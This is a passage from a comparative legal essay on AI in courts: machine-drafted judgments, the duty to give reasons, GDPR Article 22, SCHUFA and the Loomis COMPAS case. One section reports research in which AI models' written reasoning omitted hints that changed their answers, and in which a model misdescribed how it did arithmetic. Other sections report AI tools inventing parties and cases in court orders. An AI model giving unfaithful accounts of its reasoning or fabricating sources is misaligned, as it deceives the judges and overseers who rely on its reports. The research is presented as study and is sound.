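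Within those limits, federal judges run their chambers independently, hiring their own law clerks and deciding how the clerks work. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in Atlanta, asked several chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and described the exercise in a published concurring opinion. Other judges don't let their clerks use such tools. Readers could criticise Newsom's method because he disclosed it, but a colleague who does the same has no obligation to say so.

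California's rules separate administration from judging. Since late 2025, a court that allows generative AI must have a policy covering its staff and its judges' work outside adjudication. For adjudication, judges have only a recommended standard. The German presidents draw a similar line under Article 97, although California has a common law system and elected trial judges.

### Are career judges more exposed?

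Software plausibly threatens the independence of career judges more than that of common law judges, though this depends on which judges are compared. Career judges join young and depend on appraisals for promotion, and in Germany and France a ministry often supplies their tools. A federal judge in Texas holds office for life and has no superior who could read the software's logs. But many English judges start part-time and apply for a permanent post later, when senior judges' opinions of them count, and most American state judges face voters at some point.

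American legislatures have also put pressure on judges in ways that the German presidents would reject. In 2011 Kentucky made a risk score part of every bail decision and required judges to give a reason if they did not release a low-risk or moderate-risk defendant without a money bond. The economist Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. The case shows that a common law legislature can prescribe a default, but that judges may resist it. Their resistance may not have helped defendants, since many stayed in jail because of it.

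US federal judges also face pressure to work quickly. Since 1990, federal law has required public lists of judges with motions pending for more than six months, and researchers have found that judges dispose of noticeably more motions just before each list closes. A judge who used a drafting program could clear the backlog in time, while one who refused it would be named on the list. The list can therefore put pressure on judges without a written reprimand from a supervisor like the one in Karlsruhe.

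Having no central buyer also carries a risk. If hundreds of American judges independently choose the same chatbot, its tendencies could affect as many cases as the default settings in a German ministry's software. No committee will have tested the chatbot on legal work, and the supplier can change it overnight. A German judge can at least identify the authority that introduced a program and challenge that decision under section 26. An American judge who chose the product personally has no comparable decision to challenge, and the parties may never learn that it influenced their case.

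Court organisation explains these differences better than legal tradition does. The highest court in Switzerland, a civil law country, manages its own software, while judges in England, a common law country, receive a standard product through official accounts. The same supplier can appear in both traditions. Bavaria's justice ministry has tested Microsoft's Copilot for transcribing meetings, and courts around Nuremberg have tested it for administrative work separate from judging.

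## The duty to give reasons and machine-written judgments

A language model can write ten pages of legal reasons in a minute. Whether such a text satisfies a court's duty to explain its judgment depends on what "reasons" means. Suppose a judge dismisses the claim over the delayed Lisbon flight on the stated ground that a bird strike caused two hours of the delay and the remaining 85 minutes fall below the threshold. That is a legal justification, and anyone can check it against the file and the law. Something else may have actually led the judge to dismiss the claim, such as distrust of the passenger or having a finished draft in front of her at six in the evening. If a program wrote the draft, an engineer might add a technical explanation, such as which passages in the file made the word "dismissed" more likely.

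A good justification can hide the motive for a decision, as when the judges in the war crimes experiment left the defendant's character out of their written reasons. A technical explanation can be accurate but useless to a passenger who wants to appeal. The law on judgments mostly concerns justification, although some of its wording is broader.

### What courts must state

Section 313 of the German Code of Civil Procedure requires a brief summary of the factual and legal considerations on which the decision rests. Section 286 also requires judges to state the reasons that led them to believe or disbelieve a disputed fact. Read literally, both provisions require the judge's actual reasons. But an appeal court has only the text of the judgment, so in practice it checks whether the text supports the result.

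In France, Article 455 of the code of civil procedure requires the court to summarize the parties' claims and arguments and to give reasons, and a judgment without them is void. The article doesn't define adequate reasons. The Cour de cassation has quashed judgments that merely copied one side's submissions, because a judgment that only appears to be reasoned casts doubt on the court's impartiality.

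The Swiss Federal Supreme Court derives the duty to give reasons from the right to be heard in Article 29(2) of the Constitution, which doesn't mention reasons. It expects a court to state, at least briefly, the considerations that guided it. Swiss civil procedure saves judges a good deal of writing, without any software, by letting a court announce only the result at first. A party who doesn't ask for written reasons within ten days gives up the right to appeal.

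Estonia's code is the most detailed of the four. Sections 436 and 442 require a lawful and reasoned judgment that lists the facts found, the evidence for them and the law applied. The court must also analyse all the evidence and explain why it rejects a party's factual claims.

The European Court of Human Rights sets a minimum standard for the reasons courts must give in these countries and the United Kingdom. In *Hadjianastassiou v Greece* (1992), an air force officer convicted of disclosing military secrets had five days to appeal but didn't yet have the court's reasons. The Strasbourg court found a violation because a court must state its grounds clearly enough for a defendant to make use of an appeal. In *Ruiz Torija v Spain* (1994), a bar owner facing eviction argued that the landlord had sued too late, and the appeal court ordered the eviction without mentioning this defence. The Strasbourg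 court held that a court need not answer every argument but must answer one that could decide the case.

In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), a jury that answered only yes or no to the questions put to it convicted a man of taking part in the murder of a politician. The Strasbourg court accepted that juries may give no reasons, provided that the accused can understand the conviction from other things, such as the indictment and precise questions to the jury. The questions about Taxquet were too vague to explain his conviction. In all three cases, the court asked what the person affected could understand and challenge, and the authorship of the text was not at issue.

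English judges developed the duty to give reasons through their own decisions. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), two buyers sued over a survey of their flat, and the experts disagreed about its structural condition. The trial judge preferred one expert without explaining why, so the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. It held that fairness requires reasons and that having to give them concentrates the judge's mind. *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002) required judges to identify the issues vital to their conclusions and explain how they resolved them. The Court of Appeal still dismissed all three appeals before it, because it could work out from the evidence why the judges had decided as they did.

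Courts in the United States have no general duty to give reasons. Juries usually announce only a verdict, and appeal courts can be almost as brief. In *Williams v. Richardson Independent School District* (2026), three Fifth Circuit judges affirmed in two sentences, reporting that they had reviewed the briefs and the record and found no reversible error. However, federal judges who try a case without a jury must state their findings of fact and conclusions of law under Rule 52, and Rule 65 requires reasons for every injunction and restraining order.

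Some civil law courts may also decide cases without giving full reasons. Under Article 1014 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, the Cour de cassation may reject a hopeless appeal without giving specific reasons.

### Short French judgments and long English ones

An English trial judgment often runs to dozens of pages. The judge writes in the first person, describes the witnesses, explains which of them to believe and works through the precedents. A French judgment is given in the name of the whole court, contains no dissent and may be only a few pages long. The Cour de cassation replaced its single long sentence with numbered paragraphs in 2019, but its ordinary judgments have remained short.

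The American comparative lawyer Mitchel Lasser argued in *Judicial Deliberations* (2004) that much of French judges' debate about policy and fairness takes place in papers that a reporting judge and an advocate general prepare for the court. The judgment gives the result and leaves out most of that debate, so its brevity doesn't prove that French judges deliberate less.

A model can imitate French judgments more easily than English ones, and a machine-written version would lose less because French judgments reveal so little about the judge. English judgments contain claims that a model can't make on a judge's behalf. "I found Mr Smith an honest witness" is true only if the judge formed that impression. If a model writes the sentence and the judge has no view of Mr Smith, the statement is false even if Mr Smith was honest. But German judgments, like English ones, are long, so the contrast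 is between French and English styles rather than between civil law and common law.

### A sound draft and a signature

Suppose a model drafts reasons with no legal or factual mistakes, and a judge reads and signs them. If reasons need only justify the result, the court has met its duty to give reasons. The losing party can understand the decision, and an appeal court can review it, without knowing who drafted the reasons. This view is close to Volokh's proposal to evaluate a program by the opinions it writes.

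Courts have long tolerated borrowed text in judgments. In *Anderson v Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt findings written by the winning side, but it treated such findings as the trial court's own. In the English case *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), 94% of the words in a judgment came from the winner's closing submissions. The Court of Appeal was dismayed, but let the judgment stand because it was satisfied that the judge had considered both sides. Canada's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Cojocaru*. Lee (2026) explains in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* that copying alone doesn't invalidate a judgment in Canada. The loser must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not decided the issues independently.

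Law clerks are the closest comparison to machines that draft judgments. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, the South African lawyer Dario Milo (2026) recalls drafting an arbitrator's award as his assistant in 1999. The losing company learned this from the bill and went to court, but failed because the parties had agreed to the assistance and the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. The arbitrator had told Milo his views before the drafting began, and then revised the text heavily.

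That order of events matters. A judge who decides first, gives a model the main grounds and rewrites the result is using it much as the arbitrator used Milo. If she instead asks for a complete judgment and finds it convincing, she has learned mainly that the model can make one side's case sound convincing. She could test this by asking for a second draft in favour of the other party. If both read well, the quality of the writing is no evidence of who should win, and she has to choose on grounds she has worked out herself.

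The rival view is that a judgment must record the judge's own deliberation. Its best support is the second argument in *Flannery*, that writing improves the decision. American judges say an opinion "won't write" when a conclusion that looked right proves hard to defend on paper. A model almost never has this difficulty, because it can write as fluently for a bad conclusion as for a good one. Mukherjee and Chakrabarty (2026), in *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write*, raise the same question about lawyers, starting from law schools' promise to teach students to "think" like a lawyer. Nathalie Smuha's further argument, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), bases an ideal of good judging on human virtues as well as legal knowledge.

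If this view were applied strictly, much of what courts already do would be unacceptable. On a panel of three, one judge usually writes the judgment and the other two sign it. Clerks draft judgments, and nobody can verify that the printed reasons are the ones that mattered in deliberation. A weaker requirement avoids these objections. Each judge must have worked through the questions that decide the case, and the text must state grounds on which that judge really relies, though a signature is poor evidence that either condition has been met.

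The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira makes a stronger claim. According to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he holds that giving reasons is part of what makes a decision judicial. In his view, a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification specific to their case. He argues that statistical systems can't supply one because their outputs rest on correlations. He would therefore permit software to support a decision as long as human-written reasoning remains the operative legal act.

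De Oliveira's point about correlations fits a risk score well. He discusses *State v Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a COMPAS score at sentencing but required other, independent reasons for the sentence. The point fits a language model less well, since a model can write about the facts of a particular case, such as this passenger, this bird strike and these 85 minutes. Whether those sentences are good reasons for the result does not depend on how they were produced. His argument then depends on human authorship, and it does not fit American practice well as a general account of judicial power. The ruling in *Williams* bound both parties without any case-specific justification, as jury verdicts routinely do. His argument is more convincing for legal systems whose constitutions or codes require reasons.

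### Does a model's stated reasoning explain its answer?

A judge may also want to know why the model proposed a particular result. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call that reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, which is evidence against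 treating a thorough explanation as a sign of honesty.

In another 2025 experiment, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computation inside a smaller Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This explanation correctly justified the answer of 95 but did not describe how the model had reached it.

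However, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had much more trouble concealing an influence when they needed written steps to use it. This distinction applies fairly well to court work. A model calculating compensation for a diesel car probably depends on the steps it writes down. But it could judge a witness unreliable because of her grammar or surname, and still cite a discrepancy in her dates in the draft. All these models are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the method remains useful.

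Spamann and Klöhn used the same method on judges. Posner and Saran's results for GPT-4o are somewhat reassuring because the defendant's character rarely affected the model's decisions, so its legalistic explanations did not generally hide that influence. A court could run such tests on a drafting program before buying it, by changing names, addresses or the order of the arguments in old files, whereas nobody can rerun a real trial with the same judge and a different defendant.

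A judgment can be correct even if its stated reasons are not the ones that produced it, whether a machine or a judge with a hidden motive wrote it. If the stated reasons are sound, the losing party has a justification. But sound reasons may hide a bias that appears only across hundreds of cases, and a judge who checks one draft at a time cannot see it.

### Orders with invented parties

The American scandals of 2025 were simpler, because the opinions gave false reasons. On 30 June, the chambers of Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities case against CorMedix. Defence lawyers pointed out mistakes in it three weeks later. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that an early draft had gone onto the docket before the usual review. He withdrew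 the opinion and put his spoken ban on generative AI in writing.

In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools and colleges on 20 July. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, lists what the appeal court later found in that order:

- It named 11 people and organisations as plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case.
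- It attributed four phrases to the state law that do not appear in it.
- It cited declarations by four people who were nowhere in the record and may not exist.

The corrected version still cited a case that doesn't exist. Wingate (2025) wrote that a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant", and that the root cause was "a lapse in human oversight". He had called the mistakes "clerical", meaning that his staff had failed to confirm some information but the core legal reasoning was unaffected. That is hard to accept, since evidence from witnesses who may not exist can't support an injunction. His new procedure, which requires a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach a printout of every cited case, would catch invented cases but might not catch invented witnesses.

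On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated a later injunction by Wingate in the same case and ordered a different judge to take over. It cited "extraordinarily grave errors", including misreadings of Supreme Court precedent and the fabrications, but imposed no sanction. One of the three judges joined only the paragraph stating the outcome. Rule 65 had required Wingate to state reasons for his restraining order, and he had formally done so. Opposing lawyers discovered the problem in both cases because they knew the file, but a litigant without a lawyer might have missed it.

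A South African case raised the question of authorship more directly. In *FJL v TGO* (July 2026), a judgment about two children's schooling contained 11 discrepancies, including a nonexistent case. Justice Ingrid Opperman did not find that the acting judge had used AI, but she held, as Milo reports, that a judgment must reflect the judge's considered view, and that having a machine as "the true decision-maker" would breach the constitutional right to a fair hearing. The appeal judges nevertheless agreed that the children should stay at their school for the time being.

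### A tax judge who disclosed his use of AI

In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, several taxpayers sought documents from the British tax authority for their capital gains tax appeals. McNall (2025) granted the application in part and added remarks on his use of AI. McGurk (2025), in *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, finds the decision otherwise unremarkable.

Christopher McNall, a part-time judge, used AI to summarise documents and checked the summaries, but did no legal research with it. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* quotes him: "This decision has my name at the end. I am the decision-maker." He added that he had weighed the arguments and framed the order entirely himself. He thought the application well suited to AI because the parties had put their whole positions in writing. Legal Futures reports that there was no hearing and that he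 did not have to decide whether anybody was honest. He also referred to a practice direction on tribunal reasons, which encourages judges to use available tools to produce decisions quickly.

This looks acceptable on either view of the duty, because the reasons justify the order and the judge vouches for his own deliberation. His choice of case is the best part of the example, because the parties wrote the submissions and can tell whether the decision deals with them fairly. A summary of two days of oral evidence would be much harder for them to check. McNall's assurance is limited, because a judge who reads a summary first may come to the documents with fixed ideas about which points are important.

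### Quebec's ban on machine-written reasons

In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited case law that did not exist. Lee writes that the judge had used AI, but CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) treats this only as a possibility. The province's courts responded in September with joint guidelines, which contain one of the clearest rules on the subject. Judges may not use generative AI to assess evidence or credibility, interpret disputed facts, determine the outcome or formulate the reasons. They may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have written, and to find information in specified sources. They must verify the output and cannot blame the tool for an error.

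The distinction between formulating reasons and rephrasing them is workable for a translation, but less clear when a judge types six rough notes and asks for four polished pages. The model then has to supply the connections between the notes, and those may be the reasoning. Judges may use AI to help with the wording of a draft, but the guidelines also advise them not to give AI tools their draft judgments. Because the courts have no approved secure system yet, judges have hardly any safe way to get that help.

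*Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (Ziegler and Cyr, 2026) describes a dispute between an association of care homes and the public health service in which the arbitrator relied on nonexistent cases, probably generated by AI. The court annulled the award because those cases were central to his reasoning and he had in effect delegated the drafting of his reasons. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* adds that the court considered AI riskier when decision-makers use it than when lawyers do. An opponent and a judge can check the cases a lawyer cites, but an invented case in an arbitrator's reasons becomes part of a binding award.

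Quebec combines civil law and common law, so it is a useful place to look for differences due to legal tradition. The guidelines apply the same restrictions to private disputes and criminal cases.

### The American debate in late 2026

American judges are moving towards AI drafting even as the scandals continue. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports a survey by Northwestern University researchers in which 60% of 112 judges had used at least one AI tool and just over 22% used one weekly or daily. Judges interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) describes a pilot in Los Angeles with Learned Hand, a start-up that makes an AI tool for judges. The company says it has users in trial courts in ten states and at Michigan's supreme court.

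Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) quotes two federal judges who think Neals's ban is the wrong approach. Allison Goddard, in San Diego, uses AI for first drafts of some orders. Xavier Rodriguez, in Texas, wrote a 130-page ruling the traditional way and then had an AI tool draft findings of fact for the same case. He concluded that the parties could have had their ruling in two months instead of ten.

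The experiment probably overstates how much time a machine-written draft would save. Rodriguez already knew the case thoroughly when he read the draft, so he could spot mistakes at once. A judge who began with the draft would first need to learn the case, which presumably took Rodriguez many of the ten months. Even so, a saving half as large would matter to people waiting for a judgment.

By making opinions cheaper to write, AI could also let courts give reasons to people who now get none. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicted that AI would make opinions cheaper and more evenly supplied, but also less deliberative. The losing party in *Williams* could have received two pages instead of two sentences. The longer opinion would serve him better if the model worked from notes of what the judges had found unconvincing in his appeal, but it would be less honest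 than the two sentences if the model invented a plausible explanation for a vote already taken.

In November 2026, three judges discussed the subject at a conference held by the legal software company Everlaw. According to Pemberton's summary of the session, *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (2026), practical rules within a judge's chambers work better than blanket bans, and final accountability must remain with humans. Everlaw sells AI tools, so its account was unlikely to favour a ban. In early December, Lessig's *Against AI-Shaming v2* (2026) discussed the rise of AI-written judicial opinions.

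Observer Today's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) reports that a New York bill proposed by Senator Michelle Hinchey would make it misconduct for a judge to use fabricated legal authority knowingly or recklessly. The bill is narrower than its publicity suggests, because using AI would not in itself be misconduct, and neither would immaterial errors that the judge can quickly correct. It would apply equally if a careless clerk made up the authority, but it would not cover a judge who signs flawless machine-written reasons without thinking about them.

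### Must judges disclose their use of AI?

Judges are mostly not required to disclose that they used AI. McNall's disclosure went further than the English guidance requires. The American federal guidance recommends only that users consider "whether the use of AI should be disclosed", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Quebec's guidelines contain no duty to disclose either, as Lee points out. The EU's AI Act requires a label on some AI-generated text published to inform the public, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Even if that rule covers judgments, a judge who checks and signs one would probably fall within the exception.

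Lee objects that losing parties can't tell how a judgment came about unless a citation turns out to be false, so their lawyers have to check it. Lawyers should read the cited cases anyway, but many litigants have no lawyer. The usual reply is that judges don't disclose which paragraphs a clerk wrote either. That reply is fair for spelling and translation but weaker for summaries and drafts, because a clerk works for one judge, while a commercial model may make the same omission in thousands of cases.

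Naming the task for which the court used AI, as McNall did, would be more useful than a standard notice that "the court may have used AI", which would soon appear under every judgment and help nobody. Involving the parties before the decision would be more useful still. In the American Arbitration Association's construction cases, the parties check the program's summary of their submissions before it drafts an award. Courts could do the same wherever a judge intends to rely on a summary. This would take extra time, perhaps too much in a €400 claim, but it would let the parties, who know the file best, find what the summary left out.

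Procedural law already covers part of the problem. Under Article 16 of the French code of civil procedure, judges may not base a decision on a legal point they have raised themselves without first inviting the parties to comment. A judge who wanted to adopt an argument that only a model had suggested would therefore have to invite both sides to comment on it, but would not have to mention the model.

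## When is a decision "solely" automated? Article 22 and its counterparts

Procedural law requires judges to give reasons, but it rarely limits how much of a judgment a machine may produce. Data protection law comes closer. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online loan and recruitment without human involvement, so it isn't obvious how the article applies to courts.

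### The parts of Article 22

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the credit agency involved. The judgment sets three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

Suppose a court's program dismisses the claim over the delayed Lisbon flight, and the court sends out the dismissal without anyone reading it. The dismissal is clearly a "decision", a word the GDPR doesn't define and the CJEU reads broadly enough to cover a calculated probability. It also has a legal effect, because the passenger loses a claim to €400. Nearly every judgment has such an effect, but a program that only groups appeals by engine type, as OLGA does, normally has no significant effect on anyone.

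The word "solely" causes more trouble and "has long been a concern", according to *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters. If a clerk approves 200 dismissals a day with a click, a person has taken part, but only formally. In guidelines of 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

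If the program had ruled against the airline, the airline could not have relied on Article 22, which protects only human beings. One party to a lawsuit may therefore have a right to a human decision when the other does not.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the decision must evaluate something personal. The article covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that profiling is only one example. But recital 71, which explains the article, refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects", and the CJEU repeated this. On the narrow reading, a program that subtracts the scheduled arrival time from the actual one doesn't evaluate the passenger. The authorities take the wider view in their guidelines, which treat speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as automated decisions, even without profiling.

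Although the article is worded as a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. An organisation may take a solely automated decision only in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- The person has explicitly consented.
- EU or national law authorises the decision.

Litigants have no contract with the court. Every human party would have to consent, and consent is hardly given freely if the alternative is waiting two years for a judge. Courts therefore depend almost entirely on authorisation by law, which is also the natural basis for automatic payment orders.

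A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The CJEU took the minimum from recital 71: sound statistical methods, measures against errors and discrimination, and the right to obtain human intervention, state one's view and challenge the decision. The human intervention must come from the organisation responsible for the decision, so an appeal to a higher court might not be enough if nobody at the first court can reconsider the case.

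Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin and religion. An automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The machine in Vos's example, which sets damages for personal injury, would have to meet these conditions because it would need medical records.

### How far the article reaches into courts

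The GDPR applies to courts. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a dispute over a construction bill, the customer wanted the builder's staff register as evidence. The CJEU held that the Swedish court had to take the GDPR into account before ordering the outside company that kept the register to produce it.

However, Article 55(3) prevents the ordinary data protection authorities from supervising courts "acting in their judicial capacity". The CJEU interpreted this phrase broadly in a 2022 Dutch case, in which a court had let a journalist see documents from a pending case. A litigant complained to the Dutch authority, which said it had no power to act. The CJEU agreed, because the exclusion covers every operation whose supervision could influence judges' independence, including a court's decisions about what to show the press.

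A court that breached Article 22 would still be acting unlawfully, but the passenger could not complain to the regulator. He would have to appeal, sue or complain to a body within the judiciary, such as England's Judicial Data Protection Panel. The exclusion covers only courts, so a regulator could still investigate a probation service that calculates scores for judges.

Article 23 also allows EU or national law to restrict the rights in Article 22 to protect judicial independence and court proceedings, or to enforce private claims. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of fundamental rights. A parliament could probably use Article 23 to postpone a party's access to information about a program until after the hearing, but it would find a blanket exemption for machine judgments harder to justify.

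Criminal courts fall under a separate law, the EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Article 11 of the directive obliges member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them with safeguards that include at least human intervention. There is no exception for consent, so a machine could not sentence Vos's offender at his own request unless parliament had provided for it. But the directive restricts only adverse legal effects, which leaves more room for a program that closes cases in the defendant's favour.

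### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. It places a person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave like the group. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

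The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be a solely automated decision. The CJEU ruled against SCHUFA for two main reasons, although common sense supports SCHUFA's position, since it is the lender that refuses a loan.

First, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", so the score played a determining role and affected the applicant significantly.

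The CJEU also saw a gap in protection if only the bank were treated as making a decision. SCHUFA knew how the score was produced but would not have to explain it to the applicant, while the bank might have to explain it but could not. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, performing or ending a contract.

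Under this reasoning, the "solely" requirement is always met because a computer calculates the score by itself. Whether Article 22 applies then depends on how much the score influences the person who receives it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* accordingly reads the judgment as covering banks where people take part in the decision but nearly always follow the score.

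The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly". The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Nobody had to prove how often banks departed from the score, and that figure could decide a closer case.

SCHUFA may still be able to continue scoring, because a law can authorise it. Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act sets conditions for the use of scores. For instance, the data must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method, and a score cannot be based on an address alone. But the Wiesbaden court doubted that this section was sufficient, because it regulates only how others use a score, not how an agency creates it. Michalsons, a South African law firm, notes that the CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden to settle this point.

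The ruling applies most clearly to a court when the score comes from an outside body, such as a probation service. Three parties are then involved, as in the CJEU case, and the judge may not know how the program works. If the court runs the program itself, it is responsible for both the score and the judgment, so the gap that concerned the CJEU does not arise in the same way. That leaves the older question of whether a judge really examined the result.

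### What the person is entitled to know

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the CJEU decided how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, gave her little, citing trade secrecy.

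The CJEU held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

In an invented example, a program scores defendants from 1 to 10 and labels 8 and above high risk. A man with an 8 learns that he would have had a 6 if his first arrest had been at 20 instead of 16. He now knows which entry to check. If that arrest was actually his brother's, he can prove it without understanding statistics. He still cannot tell from this explanation whether age at first arrest is a fair factor, or whether the program is accurate for people like him.

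Trade secrets can still limit the explanation, but the company cannot decide this itself. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret.

A defendant in a criminal court may have a weaker claim to an explanation than a phone customer has. The Law Enforcement Directive mentions an explanation in its recitals, but its articles on access contain no right to information about a program's logic. The defendant would have to rely on the right to a fair trial and the court's duty to give reasons.

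### Loomis: a secret score at sentencing

In 2013 the police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, which are based on an interview and the defendant's criminal record. He scored as high risk for reoffending on all three scales. The judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

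Loomis argued that the score violated due process in three ways. He couldn't check its accuracy because the developer kept the weights secret. It described a group rather than him, although defendants have a right to an individualized sentence. And it took his gender into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that Loomis could verify the answers and the criminal record that went into the score, even if he could not see the calculation, and that the judge had other information about him as an individual. It also held that using gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him.

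The court did set limits. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. In addition, every report with a COMPAS score has to warn the judge that

- the developer keeps the calculation secret,
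- the score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals,
- nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population,
- studies had raised doubts about whether it puts too many minority offenders in the higher categories, and
- its developer designed it for decisions by prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing.

These warnings are accurate but give judges little they can use. A judge who reads that the score may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants can't correct for it without knowing by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court itself had trouble understanding COMPAS. Her colleagues had turned down a brief in which the developer offered to explain it.

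The doubt about minorities was disputed at the time. Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who had not reoffended within two years, COMPAS had put 45% of Black defendants in a higher risk category, but only 23% of white ones. The developer replied that a high score was right about equally often for both groups. Both statements can be true. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in another. A program labels 500 people in the first group and 250 in the second as high risk, and 60% of those labelled in each group reoffend. It has wrongly labelled 200 of the 500 people in the first group who do not reoffend (40%), but only 100 of the 700 in the second (14%). Recital 71 calls for measures against discriminatory effects but does not specify which of these two comparisons matters.

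The Wisconsin Supreme Court and the CJEU reached nearly opposite results on trade secrets. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court allowed the calculation to stay secret and required that judges be warned about the secrecy. Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, a court or authority would at least have seen the calculation and decided how much of it to reveal. The European rule is better for the defendant, as long as the court or authority can understand the calculation.

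### A judge who follows the score in 95 of 100 cases

Suppose a judge decides whether defendants stay in jail before trial. A probation service sends her a risk score for each defendant, and her decisions match the score in 95 of 100 cases.

Under *Loomis*, the record of the judge with the 95 matches hardly matters. An appeal court looks at one decision and can judge whether the score determined it only from her reasons and her own account. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. A language model could suggest another good ground for a decision in seconds, such as a missed court date or an unstable address. If she names one each time, all 95 decisions stand.

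Under the SCHUFA test, the probation service's score is arguably a decision in its own right if high scores lead to jail in almost all cases, however carefully the judge writes her rulings. The CJEU has not yet extended SCHUFA to Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, but the wording is similar enough to make this plausible. If it did, the judge's rulings would not be void, but the probation service would need a law authorising its scores, and defendants could ask a person there to review them. A service that already has such a law could carry on much as before.

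The 95% figure alone doesn't show how often the judge jails defendants rated high risk. If the program rates 20 of the 100 defendants as high risk, her five departures could all be among them. She then jails 15 of the 20, or 75%, which is not "almost all". If all five are among the 80 low-risk defendants, she jails every high-risk defendant and five others. Since SCHUFA was about the effect of a bad score, a court should look at the high-risk group separately.

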